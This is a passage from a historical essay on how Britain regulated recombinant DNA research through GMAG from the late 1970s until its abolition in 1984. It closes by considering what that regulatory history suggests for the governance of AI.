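Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the NIH's advisory committee as a non-scientist and belonged to a group that lobbied for caution, made further objections in 1982. He argued that Gorbach's letter compared altered K-12 with the disease-causing types of *E. coli* already known, and so left out the possibility of a new type. He also objected that the workshop had not settled whether K-12 could pass an inserted gene to the bacteria that normally live in the gut. The second objection is more serious, because if the gene can move to a hardier bacterium, it matters much less that K-12 soon dies.

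A second workshop, at Ascot in Berkshire in January 1978, dealt with DNA from viruses, the subject of Berg's Type 2 experiments. The NIH and EMBO sponsored it, and only five of the participants were working with recombinant DNA. The participants considered a worst case in which viral DNA had got into ordinary *E. coli* and spread through the guts of animals. They accepted that the DNA might reach the animals' cells, but judged that bacteria could not produce infectious virus particles, because they lack the necessary enzymes. They concluded that copying viral DNA in *E. coli* was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky, so it should need no stricter containment.

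This was a better argument than Falmouth's because it covered what could happen if K-12 failed to contain the hazard, and it drew less criticism. But Cassata and de Chadarevian note that GMAG received no official invitation, although the meeting took place in England and bore directly on its work.

EMBO also tested the danger from viral DNA. Researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, to other DNA and measured how readily the recombinant molecules infected mouse cells grown in the laboratory. GMAG approved the protocol, and the work involved the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and the government laboratory at Porton Down. None of the recombinants was as infective as polyoma DNA on its own, and most were significantly less so.

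The result supported the Ascot participants' reasoning, at least for one virus. It showed only that the recombinants were less infective than the natural DNA, not that they were harmless. A test on cells in a dish is also more limited than the one EMBO's committee had discussed in 1976, which was to put bacteria carrying polyoma DNA into live mice.

Basic research was also reassuring. Biologists found that animal genes work in a more complicated way than bacterial ones, which made it much less likely that a bacterium would express an animal gene by accident. The finding gave no reassurance about experiments designed to make bacteria express animal genes.

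### Curtiss's objections

The NIH relaxed the American rules in two main steps, the first in December 1978. During 1979 Wallace Rowe, a member of its advisory committee, campaigned to exempt most experiments with K-12. Rowe had helped to organise the Ascot workshop and cited his own experiments among the evidence.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had spent two and a half years developing safer strains of *E. coli*, opposed the exemption. He pointed out that much of Rowe's evidence came from specially weakened strains, but the exemption would also cover ordinary K-12. He also argued that much of the evidence had already been used to justify the 1978 relaxation, so it couldn't justify another. He cited new data suggesting that the bacteria survived hostile conditions better than people had thought. Other critics added that the NIH had not finished its own risk experiments.

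Curtiss was right about the weakened strains, since the quick death of a disabled bacterium is weak evidence about one that nobody has disabled. The complaint about using the data twice is less convincing, because old data can support a further relaxation if the first one didn't go as far as the data allowed. Rowe's side needed to show that it hadn't.

The committee voted for the exemption by ten to four, apparently with most of its members absent. The NIH director refused to exempt the work but accepted lower containment for it. The Congressional Research Service (1982) dates this change to January 1980 and says it applied to only some K-12 experiments. About 80% of all studies used K-12, so even a partial relaxation affected many experiments.

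People who wanted looser rules often argued that years of work had caused no known harm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because very few of the experiments were designed to detect hazards, and laboratories had done the work under containment, so the lack of known harm might partly reflect the precautions. Later research nevertheless supports their view of K-12. *E. coli K12 as part of biol. safety measure* (2021) reports that, in mice, it takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more K-12 than *E. coli* from patients' blood to cause comparable mortality, and concludes that K-12 strains pose no risk to humans, animals or plants.

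### Competition between countries

Scientists also compared their own rules with those abroad, and they had a reason to want the rules relaxed whatever the evidence showed. In February 1976, before most of the evidence existed, EMBO's advisory committee described the draft American guidelines in its minutes as "the upper limit of stringency necessary", on the ground that nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that the committee planned its risk experiments partly to reduce the restrictions.

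In December 1977 John Tooze of EMBO told an NIH hearing that European scientists were already doing experiments that the American rules prevented. One experiment approved in France, using DNA from an adenovirus, a common type of animal virus, went ahead at the third of the four American containment levels, although the NIH would have required the fourth. After a meeting in Milan in 1978, the American microbiologist Stanley Falkow warned the NIH that its rules would make American biologists fall behind Europe.

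EMBO's committee had cited Europe's more lenient rules to press the Americans to relax theirs. After the NIH relaxed its guidelines that December, the committee used the American change to press the Europeans, arguing that stricter rules in Europe would put European molecular biologists at a disadvantage.

Comparisons of this kind tend to loosen rules everywhere. No country's rules were the loosest for every experiment, so researchers could always find an experiment that another country treated more leniently and ask for the same treatment. When the NIH proposed the 1978 changes, it cited countries with looser rules for particular experiments but did not mention those with stricter ones.

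In April 1979, the Royal Society and the Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE), an international scientific body, held a conference at Wye College in Kent. Huzair writes that the conference left no doubt that the Americans intended to dismantle their controls. Sir John Kendrew, the head of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, recalled many of them arriving with their revised guidelines and "trying almost to steam roller us" into abolishing the regulations.

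At a COGENE meeting in May 1980, a World Health Organization representative raised the idea of international guidelines, which might have stopped countries from undercutting one another. Those present generally felt that guidelines would only help to preserve the controls.

### What changed in Britain

GMAG hoped that other European countries would adopt the Brenner scheme instead of the American rules, but the NIH relaxed those rules a month after *Nature* published the scheme. EMBO's committee advised against it, and other European countries showed little enthusiasm for it. In Britain, the Confederation of British Industry wanted parity with the United States, and scientists feared delays, extra costs and overzealous safety committees. The unions still supported GMAG's controls.

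According to Huzair, the scheme's criteria for assigning experiments to categories had come very close to the NIH guidelines by March 1979. That was only four months after GMAG published the scheme, and before the Wye conference. The Falmouth and Ascot workshops both took place before publication, so they can't easily explain why GMAG changed the criteria afterwards. The relaxation of the American guidelines is a more plausible explanation.

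The British guidelines took a new form on 1 January 1980, the same month as the second American relaxation, and GMAG was soon reviewing them again. In July the Labour MP Frank Hooley asked whether ministers would have to approve any further relaxation. Neil Macfarlane, a junior education minister, replied only that the experiments would remain subject to the Health and Safety at Work Act (Hansard, 1980). This didn't answer Hooley's question, because the Act didn't specify which containment category an experiment needed.

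An influential report on British biotechnology called on GMAG to consider urgently whether stricter controls would harm the country's industry. According to the report, the British rules were more restrictive overall than the NIH's, although GMAG was more lenient about some experiments.

*Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* describes the system that resulted. Laboratories could start Category I work after dealing only with their own safety committees. They had to give advance notice of Category II work but did not need approval. The procedure for Categories III and IV changed little. By then, laboratories in all six countries did most of their research at the lowest level of physical containment.

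The same comparison offers little evidence that British containment rules were a serious handicap by the early 1980s. Britain did require a continuous flow of air into the laboratory at Category II, while other countries required it only at their third level. But the American analysts found it hard to tell how any single requirement of this kind affected a country's competitive position. They thought Japan's limits on which organisms researchers could use probably had the greatest effect. Japan also required government permission for work in volumes above 20 litres.

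## Abolition in 1984 and use as a precedent

Once laboratories could start most of their work without waiting for GMAG, it was less obvious why Britain needed a special committee. Companies had wanted a change since the select committee's inquiry of 1978 and 1979. Russell reports that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) thought Britain was the only country that made firms disclose their plans, and that this put British workers at a "grave disadvantage". It wanted the HSE to run a new group that would take over the technical work of both GMAG and DPAG. A separate committee, like those the HSC already had for dangerous and toxic substances, would make policy. The chemical company ICI also wanted to put GMAG under a professional body such as the HSE.

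Russell wasn't convinced. Both the ABPI and ICI acknowledged that GMAG answered them quickly, so the inconvenience can't have been great. The HSE itself believed that companies preferred dealing with it partly because they had known its factory inspectors for years. Russell also thought the comparison with toxic substances was wrong, because their dangers were known while those of genetic manipulation were conjectural, and an independent committee could follow changes in knowledge better than an inspectorate. That was a good argument in 1979, but it weakened as evidence about the risks accumulated.

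In March 1983 the Labour MP Renée Short asked Margaret Thatcher in Parliament to ensure that GMAG would be no less effective if it merged with the HSE. Thatcher replied that the education secretary and the HSC would soon start consultations, and that any new arrangements would "meet current and foreseeable needs" (Hansard, 1983).

On 18 January 1984, Peter Brooke, a junior education minister, announced in a written answer in Hansard that the government would abolish GMAG. The HSC would set up an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation (ACGM) soon after GMAG members' terms ran out on 29 February. Brooke's reasons were that experts increasingly agreed that the physical hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", and that industry was making more use of large-scale processes.

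The growth of industry makes more sense as a reason for moving the work to the HSE than for abolishing a safety committee, since a factory fermenter holds far more bacteria than a laboratory flask. The HSE knew factories, while GMAG relied on the Medical Research Council for its staff. Taylor, who was ACGM's secretary, likewise says that a group based in the research councils became less appropriate as the techniques moved into industry. But neither of Brooke's reasons explains why the new committee should have no members representing the public.

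The outcome was close to what the ABPI had asked for five years earlier. Lobbying may not have brought it about, though, because officials had their own reasons for thinking the hazards were smaller. The government was also inconsistent in describing what it had done. In July 1984 Sir Keith Joseph, the education secretary, answered a question about abolished public bodies by saying that GMAG had been "reconstituted" as ACGM (Hansard (1984)). "Reconstituted" is a fair description of the work, most of which continued, but not of the membership.

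### What replaced GMAG

ACGM mainly advised on health and safety at work, though the health, environment, agriculture and industry ministers could also send it scientific and technical questions. It wrote guidance for laboratories and advised the HSE on notifications. Its first chairman was Sir Robert Williams, whose working party had written the 1976 code. Sir Hans Kornberg, who according to Brenner had helped to draft the Ashby report, took over in 1986. Taylor says the members came from "both sides of industry", meaning employers and unions, along with scientific and medical experts. So the unions kept a place, but Taylor mentions no public-interest members.

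The 1978 regulations had covered making recombinant organisms but not using them later. By the late 1980s this was a serious gap, because companies were producing drugs in fermenters and researchers wanted to plant modified crops outdoors. ACGM dealt with both under voluntary arrangements until regulations in 1989 made notification compulsory. Anyone who wanted to release a modified organism had to tell the HSE at least 90 days in advance. The 1989 regulations also required local safety committees and risk assessments, which had previously been covered only by guidance.

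The same regulations relaxed the rules for safer work. Once a centre working at the two lowest containment levels had notified the HSE of its existence, it only had to send in a yearly list of the work it had already done. The same rule applied to large-scale production with organisms that couldn't survive outside the fermenter. Work at the two highest levels still needed advance notice.

Much of this survives in the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, which apply in Great Britain. Northern Ireland has its own version, for which the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment (2015) adapted the British assessment of costs and benefits. Under the 2014 regulations, assessors of work with micro-organisms identify the harmful properties of the organism and the inserted material, set a provisional level of risk, adjust it for the circumstances and choose containment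 measures to match. The strictest measure they choose determines the containment level. A later amendment changed the item specifying the other laws and classification schemes they must consider.

There are still four containment levels. In the University of Oxford's table for its laboratories, for example, written records of staff training are not required at the first level, depend on the risk assessment at the second, and are compulsory at the third and fourth.

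HSE's *Guidance from the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification* is still not compulsory, but a laboratory that follows it will normally be complying with the law, and inspectors may use it to illustrate good practice. Parts of it have been out of date since the 2014 regulations took effect.

The present committee does not have GMAG's mixed membership. HSE's *Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification (SACGM)* dates the committee from 2004. Like GMAG, it advises on individual notified activities, but its remit is purely technical and scientific, and the list of 13 members shows no seats for unions, employers or the public.

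### What historians made of it

Russell's verdict is the most favourable. He calls GMAG "a brave attempt to form an advisory group of some legitimacy" and thinks it was quite successful. His reasons are mostly about how the system worked: it covered industry, it could change its advice as knowledge changed, and professional inspectors backed it up. He thinks the American committee looked self-serving by comparison because scientists in the field dominated it. His verdict doesn't depend on GMAG having prevented an accident, which nobody can show.

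Russell was more critical of the decisions around GMAG. Neither the Ashby nor the Williams working party seriously considered extending the pause, and hardly anyone, in Britain or abroad, consulted experts on other hazards, such as nuclear power, where a disaster is also unlikely but could be very large. Across the countries he studied, he thought governments and scientists had set up the controls much better than they relaxed them. The British record fits this view, because GMAG's changes closely followed the American ones.

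Edward Yoxen, who wrote on the regulation of genetics in the 1970s, blamed the Ashby report for failing to start a debate about wider policy at "a pivotal moment". Russell agrees and thinks the report also did damage abroad, because it influenced the Asilomar conference, which then influenced British policy.

Susan Wright, who had criticised the secrecy of the British committees, argued in a later history of the British and American controls that Asilomar set the pattern for policy. In Wright's view, it treated the issues as technical and put biomedical researchers at the centre of the decisions, which suited elite scientists and industry. GMAG's lay majority makes it a partial exception, but its members kept to questions of safety, so Wright's criticism still applies.

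David Bennett, Peter Glasner and David Travis published *The Politics of Uncertainty*, a book on the British controls, in 1986. Reviewing it in *Manipulating Genetic Research*, Kingsbury calls it a detailed and factual account of a short period in which the science moved much faster than the regulators. The book concentrates on how scientists dealt with society and the political establishment, and Kingsbury complains that it therefore misses the essence of a "unique experiment" in regulating research. This seems unfair, because the question of who should control scientists, and on whose behalf, was a large part of the experiment.

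### Who has used it as a precedent

GMAG had most of its influence while it still existed. By Russell's count, at least eleven countries had representatives of the public interest on their central committees by 1980. Canada went further than Britain, with a committee of five lay members and four scientists, only one of whom used the technique. Denmark adopted the British guidelines. Australia took its physical containment from Britain and its biological containment from the United States, and its committee reviewed proposals in advance, much as GMAG did.

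The American committee also broadened its membership, until at least a fifth of its members came from fields such as law, public attitudes and occupational health. Russell credits GMAG with this change, but public controversy in the United States could easily have produced it without a British example.

Around 1990 Taylor drew on the episode to discuss the release of modified organisms into the environment. Taylor thought this debate was in many respects "back in 1976", since neither scientists nor regulators had enough experience to answer the questions people were asking, and concluded that it was best to go step by step. Taylor also expected Britain's experience to be valuable to the rest of Europe, where new directives were about to require controls. Taylor was an HSE official and so not a neutral judge, but Britain had regulated this work by law for about ten years before any other member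 state started.

GMAG rarely comes up today. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) studies people who do biology outside universities and companies, work that the HSE oversees in Britain. It mentions GMAG as background, not as a model to copy.

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite Asilomar far more often. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports a 2015 study by Grace, which found that the scientists at Asilomar, like people worried about AI, faced new risks that were complicated to reason about. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* uses the conference and the NIH guidelines to argue that oversight and innovation can coexist. It also points out that many of the 1970s scientists worked in universities, whereas private companies employ most AI developers.

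*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer suggests that the approach to genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to develop but very risky. The report's account of recombinant DNA covers the pause, Asilomar and the American guidelines, but not GMAG. Vermeer's main lesson is that the pause worked because a small group of researchers shared norms and agreed that the risks were meaningful, so a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without similar agreement.

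Vermeer also says that recombinant DNA, unlike AI, is not a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. On this point the history resembles AI more closely than Vermeer allows, and it serves more as a warning than as a model. The report treats biological weapons as a separate subject, but people at the time couldn't separate them so easily. Russell records that genetic engineers began campaigning against military uses in 1982. In February 1984, the month GMAG's last members finished their terms, the American advisory committee agreed to let two military microbiologists copy a toxin gene. The Ashby party had also thought of malicious uses but declined to discuss them.

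Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticise the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, for borrowing the format of the Asilomar conference when it drew up its Asilomar AI principles at an invitation-only meeting in 2017. They argue that this format lets the people who build a technology decide which of its problems the public may discuss. They also note that scientists, ethicists and officials who met 25 years after the original conference agreed that the model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong. GMAG is relevant to this criticism because it was an attempt to put outsiders on the assessing body.

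Two Australian works use a later system of biotechnology regulation as their model. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff (2024) want Australia to apply its experience with gene technology to AI. Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* compares the two fields in more detail. Britain had some influence on Australia's first guidelines, but the connection is distant.

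Most of this work discusses a conference that issued recommendations, or the American guidelines that followed. The British arrangements for getting laboratories and companies to comply have received much less attention.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

Advance notice is probably the easiest British arrangement to copy. It also avoids part of Vermeer's objection, because people who disagree about how dangerous something is may still agree that somebody should know about it. British scientists disagreed about the hazards in 1978 but still had to notify GMAG.

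GMAG could estimate an experiment's danger from the proposal, before anyone did the experiment, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. A regulator notified before training would know who was building what, and with how much computing power, but would need another assessment before the developer released the model.

Notice also depends on the honesty of the people giving it. In 1980 a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, used a virus in a way that broke the NIH rules, and said afterwards that he had mistaken it for a different virus. Four graduate students in the laboratory had recognised the problem and reported it. Britain's local safety committees, which included staff representatives, gave people like these students a place to report such problems, and AI companies could have something similar.

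Existing safety law is harder to transfer. Russell found that most countries had no law as suitable as Britain's 1974 Act. The Act required employers to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, meaning with precautions in proportion to the risk. HSE inspectors could then judge laboratories against GMAG's guidance. An AI regulator could use a similar general duty in the same way. But the British regulations of 1978 dealt with what happened in the laboratory, whereas much of the possible harm from AI would come from what customers do with it.

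Covering private firms matters more for AI than it did for recombinant DNA, and the British example is encouraging but limited. GMAG brought companies in when most had only begun to take an interest. According to Russell, fears had already declined by the time large-scale production was close. GMAG therefore never had to restrain an industry that had a great deal of money at stake and was handling a serious hazard. Even so, its modest demands led the ABPI and ICI to ask for its replacement. AI companies have far more to lose from a delay than British drug firms did in 1979.

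It is also unclear who the lay members of a similar body for AI should be. In Britain a union could represent the laboratory workers most at risk, but the people most exposed to AI mostly don't work for the companies that make it, and no single organisation represents them. To answer Blue and Hogan's criticism, lay members would also need permission to discuss more than safety.

Revising the rules as evidence arrived worked in Britain partly because most laboratories kept using K-12, so each reassuring result also applied to the next experiment. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and evidence that one model is safe may be of little use in judging its successor. GMAG had little practice at tightening rules, but an AI committee that copied it would have to be as ready to tighten them as to relax them.

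The British system was also small. Russell lists 45 laboratories in Britain in 1980, few enough for one committee and a handful of specialist inspectors to oversee. This weakens the comparison with AI greatly for models that anyone can download and modify, but less for the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

The comparison is weakest on containment. A weakened bacterium would probably die if it escaped from the laboratory, but a trained AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Vermeer gives the example of strong encryption. American export restrictions probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway. Vermeer therefore advises governments to be wary of any scheme that relies on controlling the distribution of software or models. Computing hardware is easier to inspect, and an inspectorate like the HSE could visit a data centre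 much as it visited a laboratory. But if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, as Vermeer warns, inspectors won't know which premises to visit.
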